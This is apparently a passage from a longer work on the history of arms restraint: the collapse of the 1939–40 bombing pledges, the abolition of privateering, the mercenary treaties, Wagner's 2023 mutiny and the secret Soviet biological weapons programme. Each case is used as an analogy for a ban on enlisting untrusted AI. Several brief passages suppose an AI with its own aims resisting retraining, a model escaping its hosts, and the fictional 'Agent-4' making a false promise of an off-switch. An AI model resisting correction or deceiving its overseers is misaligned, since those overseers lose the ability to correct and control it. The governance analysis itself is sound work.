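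## The collapse of restraint on bombing cities, 1939–1940

Britain and Germany also promised not to bomb each other's civilians. Unlike their restraint over gas, this promise lasted only about eight months in the west. By late September 1940, British bombers were raiding Berlin and German bombers were attacking London every night.

### Three replies to Roosevelt

The fullest set of rules on bombing was only a draft. In February 1923, lawyers from six countries finished the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also covered air warfare. Article 24 allowed bombing only of military objectives, defined as targets whose destruction would give the attacker a distinct military advantage. Arms factories and military railways qualified, and many of them were in cities. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934)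 described the draft as the best thinking so far on the subject, but no government had ratified it. According to Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, a British minister explained that the powers concerned could not all agree on it.

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise never to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents kept the same rule. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (1939). Britain, France and Germany all agreed, but each restated the rule as a promise to bomb only "military objectives". Their wording arguably allowed them to bomb an aircraft factory in an unfortified city, which Roosevelt's clearly prohibited.

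All three promises were conditional. The British Embassy (1939) in Washington replied that Britain would observe the limit on the understanding that its opponents did too. *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (1939) reports that France reserved the right to take whatever action it thought appropriate if its opponents didn't. Hitler called his endorsement unconditional, then added that his enemies' compliance was a "self-evident prerequisite", according to Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939). None of the three governments said what would count as a breach, who would judge it or how far a reply could go.

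On 3 September the UK Government (1939) and France narrowed their promise, saying they would bomb only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word". The orders that the UK Government showed Washington nine days later allowed attacks on bases, troops and military stores but not on factories. They forbade commanders to relax these limits even in retaliation. But they also described the policy as one that might be expedient at the start of the war, and as stricter than international law required, which left Britain room to loosen it later.

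### Warsaw and the quiet months in the west

German aircraft bombed Polish towns from the first day of the invasion. On 25 September they dropped hundreds of tons of bombs on Warsaw, which surrendered within three days. Germany considered Warsaw a defended city and therefore a legitimate target, and Legro notes that historians still disagree about this. Many people abroad had already condemned the bombing before the heaviest raid. The Spectator (1939) called the bombing of open towns Germany's real answer to Roosevelt, and Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, said he was deeply shocked.

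Britain and France could have treated their promises as void. In the House of Lords, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, said he saw nothing in Hitler's pledge that excluded Poland. Yet neither country bombed German cities in reply, because both expected to suffer more than Germany would. British planners had estimated in 1934 that a week of German bombing might cause 150,000 casualties, and the head of Bomber Command had warned in 1938 that an attempt to bomb Germany might end in disaster.

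They were wrong about the immediate danger. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the US Air Force, concludes that Germany couldn't have delivered such a blow before it captured bases closer to Britain. Hitler also had reasons to wait. He wanted a settlement with Britain after defeating France, and he thought of terror bombing as a way to finish off an already beaten enemy.

During these months, the two sides kept at least one incident from escalating. In March 1940 a German raid on the British fleet at Scapa Flow killed a civilian on land. Britain responded by bombing a German seaplane base on the island of Sylt, a military target even by Britain's own narrow definition, and the exchange went no further.

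### Five days in May

On 10 May, as Germany attacked in the west, German bombers on their way to a French airfield lost their way and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies and threatened to answer any further raid on a German town with five times as many aircraft. TIME's *Germany* described the raid as the start of terror bombing of undefended cities on the western front. A researcher writing in the German journal APuZ (1956) found that the archives did not support the official account.

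The British government knew that its own bombers had not attacked Freiburg. On the day of the attack, it announced that it would take any action it thought appropriate if Germany bombed civilians in Britain, France or any country Britain was helping.

British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, while ministers were still debating whether to allow such attacks. Legro says this first raid may have been accidental, and one historian has suggested that Bomber Command acted on its own authority.

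On 14 May, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while Dutch and German officers were negotiating the city's surrender. About 850 people died, but Allied reports soon put the figure at 30,000. The Germans said that Dutch troops were defending the city and that a signal to call off the attack had reached only some of the bombers. People in London saw the attack as the deliberate destruction of a city.

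The next day the British Cabinet allowed bombing east of the Rhine, and about 100 aircraft set out that night for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. According to Sallagar, ministers were responding to Rotterdam and to the desperate situation in France. They dropped the narrow definition and allowed attacks on targets "as closely related as possible to purely military establishments". They probably believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose.

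British leaders hoped the raids would disrupt the German advance and draw German aircraft away from France. Eight days earlier, Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. He became prime minister on 10 May, and by 15 May losing France was a greater danger than provoking Germany.

Germany had threatened fivefold revenge for any further raid on its towns, but when British bombers attacked them, it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody on the British side had acted rashly, or that the RAF had acted without orders. The German air force was busy helping the army, and he still hoped Britain would make peace.

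### From London to Berlin and back

By August Hitler had given up hope of an early peace, and the German air force was trying to destroy the British one before an invasion. Hitler still forbade attacks on London. On the night of 24 August, twelve bombers missed aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London and bombed the city instead, killing four people. Hitler was furious, and the crews were transferred to the infantry as punishment.

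Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers left for Berlin that night. Legro suspects that Churchill knew the bombing of London was a mistake, since a government that had decided to attack an enemy capital would hardly send only twelve aircraft. British codebreakers may also have learned of Hitler's ban, though the evidence is a single uncorroborated interview. In any case, Churchill had been interested in bombing Berlin since July, when he asked for preparations to be complete by 1 September.

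More British raids on Berlin followed. On 4 September Hitler promised to wipe out British cities, and on 7 September more than 300 German bombers attacked London in daylight. Hitler presented the attack as retaliation, which Sallagar considers a false excuse. Sallagar thinks Hitler was trying to escape an embarrassment of his own making. He had repeatedly postponed a much-advertised invasion that he doubted would succeed, and destroying London might distract attention from the delay or even make Britain surrender.

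Even then, Hitler continued to speak of military objectives. A week later his air force chief of staff asked to bomb residential districts, and Hitler refused for the time being, preferring docks, factories and railways. Attacks on the docks also hit the people who lived beside them.

### Accident or self-interest

One explanation is that restraint collapsed through a series of accidents and reprisals, much like Jervis's spiral. Navigators got lost, bombs missed, and each government mistook the other's errors for policy. Because the rule allowed attacks on targets inside cities, the people being bombed couldn't tell a badly aimed raid from a deliberate attack on civilians.

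Sallagar's account of the British side supports part of this. Britain moved gradually towards bombing whole cities because its crews couldn't find smaller targets at night, and the Cabinet was largely approving existing practice when it made civilian morale the main target in 1942. According to a Naval War College study, Churchill was still describing the war as "a military and not a civilian war" in 1940.

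But similar incidents had opposite results. Germany overlooked three months of British raids on its territory, while Britain retaliated within a day for one small raid on London. Legro adds that neither side risked much by waiting to find out what had happened, because no single raid could have crippled either country. The fear of being struck first, which drives many spirals of escalation, was therefore weak.

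Legro attributes the difference to military culture. The British air force had taught its officers since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Its longtime chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1, and he kept officers who agreed with him. German airmen expected mainly to support the army. Legro, citing the historian Richard Overy, notes that Germany even required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them less suitable for long-range attacks on cities.

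He finds a similar contrast at sea, where both countries had promised not to sink passenger or merchant ships without first making sure the people on board were safe. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, despite strict orders from Hitler to observe the rule. The German submarine service had trained to attack merchant ships. In December a British submarine found the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop it for inspection instead of torpedoing it. The liner escaped when a German aircraft appeared. By then Germany had largely abandoned the rule against Britain. Britain kept to it until the following spring, but the rule hindered Britain much less because its warships had already cleared most German merchant ships from the seas.

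The other main explanation is that each government dropped the rule on bombing when it seemed to get in the way. In his 1963 article *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe*, the political scientist George Quester pointed out that the restraints lasted unexpectedly long for a war people remember as total. In a later book he suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke attacks on London and so relieve the airfields that Britain's defence depended on. The attacks on London did relieve the airfields, but Legro finds little direct evidence that Churchill intended this. Sallagar also objects that the airfields were not yet in serious trouble on 24 August.

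The case that self-interest mattered doesn't depend on Quester's theory about Berlin. Overy argues in *The Bombing War* (2013) that Britain began bombing Germany in May mainly because of the crisis in France, and that Germany attacked London in September as part of its preparations for invasion. The timing is also consistent with self-interest. Britain kept the rule after the bombing of Warsaw, when it had little to gain from breaking it, but broke it when France was collapsing. Germany kept the rule while it wanted peace with Britain and broke it when peace no longer seemed likely.

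Self-interest explains the two largest steps, on 15 May and 7 September, better than accident does. Accidents mattered more to the timing of the first Berlin raid and to the gradual widening of Britain's targets. Leaders who acted from self-interest may still have misjudged it. Sallagar thinks Hitler would have done better to keep attacking the British air force, or to leave Britain alone and save his strength for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

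### Whether a clearer line would have held

The rule that aircraft could bomb only "military objectives" was a poor one, partly because crews could break it while trying to obey it. In British trials before the war, only about 3% of bombs dropped from high altitude in daylight hit their target. An army could avoid using gas by leaving the shells in storage, but an air force that bombed a railway station at night was almost certain to hit houses too.

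Two clearer lines emerged in 1940. One was the German border, which Britain knowingly crossed on 15 May. The other was the ban on bombing capitals, though it was unclear what counted as part of a capital. On 15 August, German bombers killed more than 60 people at Croydon, on the outskirts of London, and Britain did not raid Berlin in response. A clearer boundary might have prevented some arguments, but it would not have stopped a government that had decided to cross it.

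A total ban on bombing towns would have been easy to recognise, but it would have protected German factories and railways when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. Gas was easier to give up because generals could use explosives for most of the same purposes.

Better communication might have helped in August. Germany had sent its pledge on gas to London through the Swiss. Hitler could have used the same route to say that the bombing of London was a mistake and that he had punished the crews, much as the Allied commander at Anzio later explained the escape of gas. This might have delayed the raid on Berlin, or at least made it harder to justify. It would have done nothing about Freiburg, where the German government was spreading a false story, and little about the Ruhr, which Britain bombed deliberately.

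Incentives could change in the same way for two factions that agreed to restrain an untrusted AI if one of them began to lose. In the worked example at L = 400, a faction with an even chance of victory gets 50 points from mutual restraint and 41 from enlisting the AI alone. If battlefield defeats cut its unaided chance to 30%, restraint is worth only 30 points. Enlisting the AI would then be the better choice if it still offered a 90% chance of victory, even if the faction understood the rule perfectly and was certain that its rival was keeping it.

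## The abolition of privateering and the bans on mercenaries

The promises about gas and bombing limited what a state could do to its enemy. An 1856 declaration is a closer parallel to not enlisting an untrusted AI, because the governments that signed it agreed not to enlist a kind of helper, the privateer. Privateers have since disappeared. Three later treaties tried to do the same with mercenaries, but mercenaries still exist.

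### How privateering worked

A privateer was a privately owned warship with a government's permission, called a *letter of marque*, to capture enemy merchant ships. The owners paid for the ship, guns and crew, and usually left a deposit that they would lose if the crew misbehaved. The crew brought a captured ship into port, where a *prize court* decided whether they had taken it lawfully. If so, the owners and crew sold the ship and its cargo and shared the money.

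Privateers cost a government almost nothing in peacetime, which suited countries with small navies. William Marcy, the US secretary of state, explained their military value in an 1856 note, reprinted in *The Declaration of Paris 1856* (Piggott, 1919). If two countries had equally large merchant fleets but very unequal navies, he argued, the stronger could contain the other's warships with half its navy or less and use the rest to destroy the other's trade. But if the weaker country sent out privateers, the stronger would have to scatter its warships to protect its own merchant ships. American privateers captured more than a thousand British ships in the War of 1812.

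Privateers worked for profit, often far from anyone who could supervise them. They sometimes robbed neutral ships, and their government then had to answer for it. In 1861 the British foreign secretary said he would hold any government that issued letters of marque liable for British losses if its privateers broke the rules.

### The bargain of 1856

Early in 1854, as Britain and France prepared to fight Russia in the Crimean War, the French government learned that the tsar was seeking American consent to issue Russian letters of marque to US citizens. Nothing came of it, but the plan might have given Russia a fleet of raiders from a neutral country. Britain and France themselves renounced privateers and agreed not to seize enemy goods on neutral ships or neutral goods on enemy ships. According to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, they originally meant this arrangement to last only for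 the war.

When the war ended, seven powers made it permanent. They signed the Declaration of Paris on 16 April 1856, and the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes the text as *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. It has four rules:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband (war supplies).
3. Neutral goods, except contraband, are safe on enemy ships.
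4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to prevent access to the enemy's coast.

The second rule reversed centuries of British practice. The historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer argues in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) that Britain accepted it in exchange for the first, because privateers were central to American plans for a war with Britain. Other governments had to accept all four rules or none, so trading countries that wanted protection for their cargoes had to give up privateers, and most did.

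The Declaration also has a reciprocity clause, on which Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, had insisted. It binds members only towards one another, so a member could still send privateers against a country that stayed out. The Spectator's *Mr. Marcy on Privateering* complained that Britain had bound itself towards countries whose privateers it didn't fear, and so weakened itself against the United States, the one country whose privateers worried it. This was legally wrong, because Britain could still use privateers against the United States, though it no longer wanted to.

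### Why the United States refused

Marcy compared privateers to the volunteers who joined the American army in wartime. Without privateers, he wrote, the United States would have to keep a large permanent navy, which it considered expensive and a danger to liberty. He was not surprised that strong naval powers would give up privateering, which they hardly needed, if weaker ones gave up their "most effective means of defending their maritime rights."

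He also doubted that anyone could define a privateer. Every country decides which ships belong to its navy, and naval crews received prize money too. If countries disagreed about whether a ship was a privateer, the country with the strongest navy would decide.

Marcy then made a counter-offer, later called the *Marcy amendment*. The United States would give up privateers if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea, apart from contraband. That would have removed the main reason a weak naval power needed privateers. France and Russia viewed the offer favourably, according to an American diplomat's letter published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014), says the proposal nearly isolated Britain after merchants in Bremen took it up. But a new American president suspended the talks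 in 1857. When the United States raised the idea again in 1861, Britain rejected it on the grounds that it would reduce the power of every country with a navy.

### The Confederacy's privateers

In April 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, invited shipowners to apply for letters of marque. The Union now had good reason to want privateering banned, so it offered to join the Declaration without Marcy's amendment. American diplomats hoped that Britain and France would then have to treat Confederate privateers as pirates.

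Britain was willing to sign, but only with a written statement that its signature had no bearing on the war. The Union refused and the talks collapsed. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, wrote that if the Union had made its offer as soon as the Confederacy announced its plans, Britain and France could probably have persuaded the Confederates not to issue letters of marque. By June the privateers were at sea and doing well. In August the Confederate Congress accepted the other three rules but kept the right to use privateers.

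The Union threatened to hang captured privateers as pirates. Davis threatened to execute prisoners of war in return, and the Union backed down and held the privateers as prisoners, according to Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022).

Neutral countries did more damage to Confederate privateering. Britain, and then other neutrals, barred both sides from bringing captured ships into their ports. The Union could still use its own harbours, but the Confederacy's were under blockade, so a Confederate privateer that captured a ship in the Atlantic had nowhere to sell it. Scott Wagner, in the *International Journal of Naval History*, finds that Confederate privateers worked almost entirely in home waters and had largely disappeared by 1862.

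Northern merchants were not much safer. The Confederacy replaced privateers with commerce raiders, which were warships under naval officers. The raiders couldn't bring captured ships into neutral ports either, so they burned them. One raider, the *Alabama*, took more than 60 ships.

### Prussia, Spain and the converted liner

Prussia had joined the Declaration, but in 1870 it was at war with France, whose navy was far stronger. It first renounced the capture of French merchant ships, apparently hoping that France would do the same, but France didn't. On 24 July Prussia announced a volunteer navy. Shipowners would lend their ships and hire the crews, who would wear naval uniform and obey naval discipline. The state would pay a bonus of 15,000 to 50,000 thalers for each French vessel they sank, depending on its size (Lemnitzer, 2014, *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'*).

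France called the volunteer navy privateering under another name. British government lawyers disagreed, because the crews would be under naval command. The navy never put to sea, so there is no evidence of how much difference the crews' uniforms would have made.

Later in the war the Prussian leader, Otto von Bismarck, decided that French breaches of the Declaration entitled him to attack French trade without limit. The reciprocity clause dealt with countries that had not joined, but the Declaration had no rule for how a member could respond when another member broke it. Hattendorf notes that Germany used Bismarck's interpretation again to justify unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

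The United States and Spain, which went to war in 1898, had both refused to join the Declaration of Paris. The United States announced at once that it would not use privateers, and President McKinley repeated this in *Proclamation 413*. But it avoided a permanent commitment. An American diplomatic letter published by the Naval History and Heritage Command states a preference for giving up the right for the time being without any promise that would be "binding against us in the future." Spain kept the right to issue letters of marque but never used it. Its foreign minister told his ambassadors that Spain would issue them only if other countries failed to stay neutral, which Scott Wagner interprets as a warning to Britain.

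A Spanish admiral thought that civilians could no longer handle modern warships, which would make the ban on privateering unnecessary. Scott Wagner disputes this. The US Navy took over four fast passenger liners and put naval captains in charge, but kept the civilian crews. The liners scouted, cut telegraph cables and captured Spanish ships, and their crews received prize money. A Spanish officer said this was undoubtedly privateering. The Spanish government had similar plans, and told Britain that it would organise its auxiliary cruisers on the model of the Prussian decree, according to Hansard.

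The 1907 Hague peace conference made the distinction that Marcy had thought impossible. A merchant ship could become a warship if its commander held a naval commission and was on the navy list, and its crew was under naval discipline. Crawford, also writing in the *International Journal of Naval History*, notes that the United States joined neither this agreement nor the Declaration, yet had commissioned no privateers since the War of 1812. Spain joined the Declaration in 1908 and Mexico in 1909.

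### Why privateering ended

Lemnitzer argues that privateering ended because the strongest naval power wanted it to end and offered other countries something valuable in return. The Declaration also closed most of the world's ports to privateers, which made privateering unprofitable even for countries that hadn't signed. The Confederate case supports him. The Confederacy had never promised to give up privateering, so the promise didn't stop it, but owners who couldn't sell captured ships had little reason to fit out another privateer.

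The political scientist Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), puts more weight on control. Rulers had licensed private violence for centuries because it was cheap and they could deny responsibility for it. But the people they licensed had their own interests and sometimes drew them into disputes with other states. Governments gradually came to prefer a monopoly on violence to the option of hiring others to carry it out.

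Thomson's account fits what happened after 1856 better than an explanation based on concern for merchants. Governments kept attacking trade, first with commerce raiders and then with submarines, but used their own officers to do it. The protection for cargoes largely collapsed in the First World War, while the ban on privateers survived.

The ban on privateering survived partly because it required so little of governments. A government that wanted private ships could put them under naval command and use them for much the same work. The United States gave up privateers in 1898, when its navy was stronger than Spain's and did not need them. Since 1861, few governments have had to choose between using privateers and losing a war at sea, which was the choice Marcy worried about.

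A ban on privateers was also easy to enforce because breaches were hard to hide. A captain had to show his letter of marque to avoid being hanged as a pirate, and the letter was proof of the breach. He also had to bring his captures into port and ask a court for permission to sell them.

### Three treaties against mercenaries

The mercenary treaties came mostly from newly independent states, particularly in Africa, after European mercenaries had fought in the Congo, Nigeria and Angola. In 1976 Angola tried 13 captured mercenaries and executed four.

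Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, doesn't prohibit hiring mercenaries. It says that a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war, so his captors can prosecute him for fighting. To count as a mercenary, a person must meet all six conditions:

- somebody recruited him specially to fight in the conflict;
- he actually takes a direct part in the fighting;
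- his main motive is private gain, and his employer has promised him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank receive;
- he is neither a citizen of a country in the conflict nor a resident of territory that one controls;
- he does not belong to the armed forces of either side;
- no other state has sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

A fighter must meet every criterion to count as a mercenary, so an employer can keep its recruits outside the definition by giving them citizenship, enrolling them in its army or paying them ordinary wages. The historian Geoffrey Best joked that any mercenary who couldn't get out of the definition deserved to be shot, and his lawyer with him. The article also does not apply to most civil wars.

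The Organisation of African Unity adopted a convention against mercenaries in 1977, and it took effect in 1985. The convention makes it a crime to use mercenaries against another state or a movement for self-determination, but it doesn't clearly stop a government from hiring them against its own rebels. The United Nations adopted a broader convention in 1989, which bans recruiting, using, financing or training mercenaries. It took effect only in 2001, when it reached the required 22 members. By 2023 fewer than 40 states had joined, and none was a permanent member of the Security Council.

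Angola signed the UN convention against mercenaries in 1990. Three years later it hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, to help fight the rebel movement UNITA. Sierra Leone hired the same company in 1995. When Papua New Guinea hired the British company Sandline in 1997, the contract made its employees special constables, which helped keep them outside the legal definition of a mercenary.

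Private companies then became a normal part of war. The Congressional Research Service counted about 155,000 Pentagon contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan in March 2011, compared with 145,000 American troops. Most of the contractors cooked, drove or repaired things, and fewer than one in five provided security. Many of the guards were American, or said they were only defending people and buildings, so the treaties didn't cover them. In 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which sets out good practice for hiring such companies but includes no bans.

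### A strong norm and weak law

The political scientist Sarah Percy thinks states care about the use of mercenaries even though these treaties are weak. In *Mercenaries* (2007), she traces a moral objection to them that is centuries older than the law. People dislike mercenaries because they fight for money instead of a cause and because no legitimate authority fully controls them. She thinks this objection helps explain why states moved to citizen armies in the nineteenth century, and why modern security companies insist they are not mercenaries and mostly avoid attacking anyone.

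Percy argues that the objection to mercenaries helped to produce bad law. Because the objection was to their motive, the drafters made motive part of the definition. They also wanted to exempt foreigners whom few people considered mercenaries, such as volunteers who fought for their beliefs, the Nepalese Gurkhas in the British army and the French Foreign Legion. Each exemption was reasonable, but together they narrowed the definition so much that hardly anyone meets it.

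Her evidence is good for the great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries but weaker for governments that were losing wars. Angola and Sierra Leone had good reason to dislike mercenaries, but hired them when rebels threatened to take power. Russia, a great power, has since used them too.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Russian state funded the Wagner Group, a Russian military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Russian law prohibits mercenaries, and for years the government denied any connection with Wagner, which made the company useful for operations it didn't want to admit to. Most of Wagner's fighters in Ukraine were Russian citizens, so Article 47 did not cover them.

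In 2022 the Russian army was short of infantry, and Prigozhin was allowed to recruit in prisons. American officials estimated that he had about 50,000 men in Ukraine by the end of the year, 40,000 of them convicts. Wagner led the long and bloody assault on Bakhmut, which fell in May 2023. By then Prigozhin had spent months publicly accusing the defence minister and the army's chief of staff of incompetence and of withholding ammunition, and the Kremlin tolerated this while it needed his troops.

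On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused. On 23 June he accused the army of attacking his camps. The next morning his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, which was directing much of the war, and a column set off for Moscow. It shot down several Russian aircraft and met little resistance on the ground. By evening it was about 200 kilometres from the capital, according to Prigozhin. He then turned back under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

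President Putin said a few days later that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the previous year. In July he told a newspaper that Wagner did not legally exist. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. American officials thought an explosion had caused it, and the Kremlin denied responsibility. The defence ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

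Wagner had fought for Russia for nine years, so anyone who ignored what Prigozhin was saying would have had little warning from its record. It rebelled when its employer tried to bring it under control, much as an AI with its own aims might resist retraining. Prigozhin said he only wanted to remove the military leadership. He gave up within a day, and Russia's front line held.

### A ban on enlisting an untrusted AI

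A rule against enlisting untrusted AIs could easily repeat the mercenary treaties' mistake of relying on motive, since an AI's aims are at least as hard to prove as a mercenary's. The ban on privateers avoided this problem because it applied to something governments did, issuing letters of marque, so nobody had to judge a captain's motives. AI rules that depend on an event, such as hosting an escaped model or connecting an AI to weapons, are closest to that ban.

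They would still be harder to enforce, because a faction that enlists an AI needs neither a letter of marque nor a prize court.

An AI needs chips, electricity and often somebody else's data centre. Outsiders might be able to withhold some of these, and a faction that couldn't get them would gain less from enlisting an AI. In the worked example at L = 100, if a shortage of hardware cut the lone user's chance of victory from 90% to less than two-thirds, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Withholding hardware would work best against a rebel army with no computers of its own. It would do little to a country that made its own chips, just as closing British ports did less harm to the Union than to the Confederacy.

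Navies could give up privateers because they could have the same ships under their own officers. That substitute is the hardest part of the precedent to copy, because putting an untrusted AI under military command would not make it trustworthy, just as Agent-4's promise of an off-switch did not make it trustworthy in Veld's story. A faction would have to use a safer AI or do without. If the safer AI were almost as good, the faction would lose little by giving up the untrusted one, and a ban could last for the same reason that the ban on privateers did.

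A faction with no alternative would be in the position Marcy described and would probably refuse a ban, as he did. Most weak naval powers joined the Declaration of Paris because it offered them safer trade, but the mercenary treaties offered a government threatened by rebels nothing to replace the soldiers it was supposed to refuse. A ban on untrusted AIs would need to give the weaker side something it valued about as much as the AI's help, such as access to a safer AI or protection from the attack it feared. The ban would also need to offer this before the fighting started, unlike the Union's offer to give up privateers, which came when the Confederacy was already using them.

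## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

Germ weapons are much easier to hide than privateers, which could hardly operate without revealing what they were. The 1972 treaty that banned germ weapons provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, then broke it for about two decades by running the largest biological weapons programme any country has run.

### A ban without inspectors

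On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and convert its factories to peaceful work. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that no treaty required this. Nixon also set no conditions. The weapons he gave up were usable. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that by 1969 the American military had approved seven agents and could make 650 tons a month.

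Nixon also endorsed the aims of a treaty Britain had proposed to cover only biological weapons, which diplomats had previously always discussed together with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it agreed to settle the final wording with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

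The Convention bans developing, making and storing biological weapons, but it doesn't ban any germ outright. Laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines and study disease, so members may keep types and quantities they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the treaty has no formal measures to check whether members comply. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

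### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, according to Leitenberg. The main aim was to use genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

Much of this work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 and 1974. It looked like part of the civilian drug and biotechnology industry but answered to the defence ministry. Davis, who helped British intelligence debrief the programme's first defector, says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

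Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to more than 50,000. Davis adds 15,000 at the defence ministry's own laboratories, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives 65,000 for the whole programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight of these were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war.

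The main agents included the germs that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox, tularaemia and glanders, as well as the Marburg virus. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, though the stocks still contained only unmodified germs. Davis says missiles with plague warheads were ready to launch before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads and says the Soviet weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the mainland United States except Alaska. Leitenberg's account seems better supported, since he and a colleague spent about a decade interviewing people from the programme.

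The Soviet government classified the programme even more strictly than its nuclear weapons, partly because the programme was illegal. Western governments made it easy to hide by closing intelligence desks and cutting budgets for biological defence after 1972. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous".

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Anthrax had long been present among livestock in the region, and sheep in nearby villages were dying of it. The authorities put up posters warning about uninspected meat and burned such meat at roadblocks.

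In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to scientists in the United States, saying that 79 of 96 patients had caught anthrax from food. One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought their case plausible but wanted more evidence. He was able to visit the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what his team found.

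The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation, and from gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

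They then worked out where patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. About nine in ten of those they could place had been in a strip some four kilometres long that ran south from a military microbiology laboratory. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Several victims lived elsewhere and had come to the area only for army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely again that month.

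Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the laboratory into the air on 2 April. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and about a gram. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

The map disproved the story about the meat, but it didn't show whether the laboratory was making weapons. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Convention allows, and Meselson's team could not establish what work had caused the release.

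### Defectors, visits and an admission

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The following spring, Britain and the United States privately asked Moscow to shut the programme down. According to slides published by CISSM (2013), Alibekov took a written denial to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

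Leitenberg counts up to 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders or officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he kept denying it. He was losing control of the country and depended on hardliners, and his military officials routinely lied to him.

In January 1991 a British and American team visited Biopreparat sites for the first time, and that December Alibekov joined a Soviet team that toured former weapons sites in the United States. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that the trip convinced him the American programme had ended, but that his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. He left for the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet programme to officials there.

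President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. In September, Russia promised Britain and the United States unlimited access to non-military biological sites. The three governments also agreed to discuss inspections of military ones, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). By early 1994 their experts had visited five sites, none of them military, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994). The talks about military laboratories ended in 1996 without opening them. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

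British and American officials thus had a defector's detailed evidence by 1989, but the programme continued for more than two years, until the Soviet state collapsed. Some of it may have continued after that.

### Why Moscow cheated

Many of the people who made the weapons believed the United States was making them too. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reports that the KGB required scientists to attend briefings where its officers told them so. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but its leader complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet officials could also claim that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

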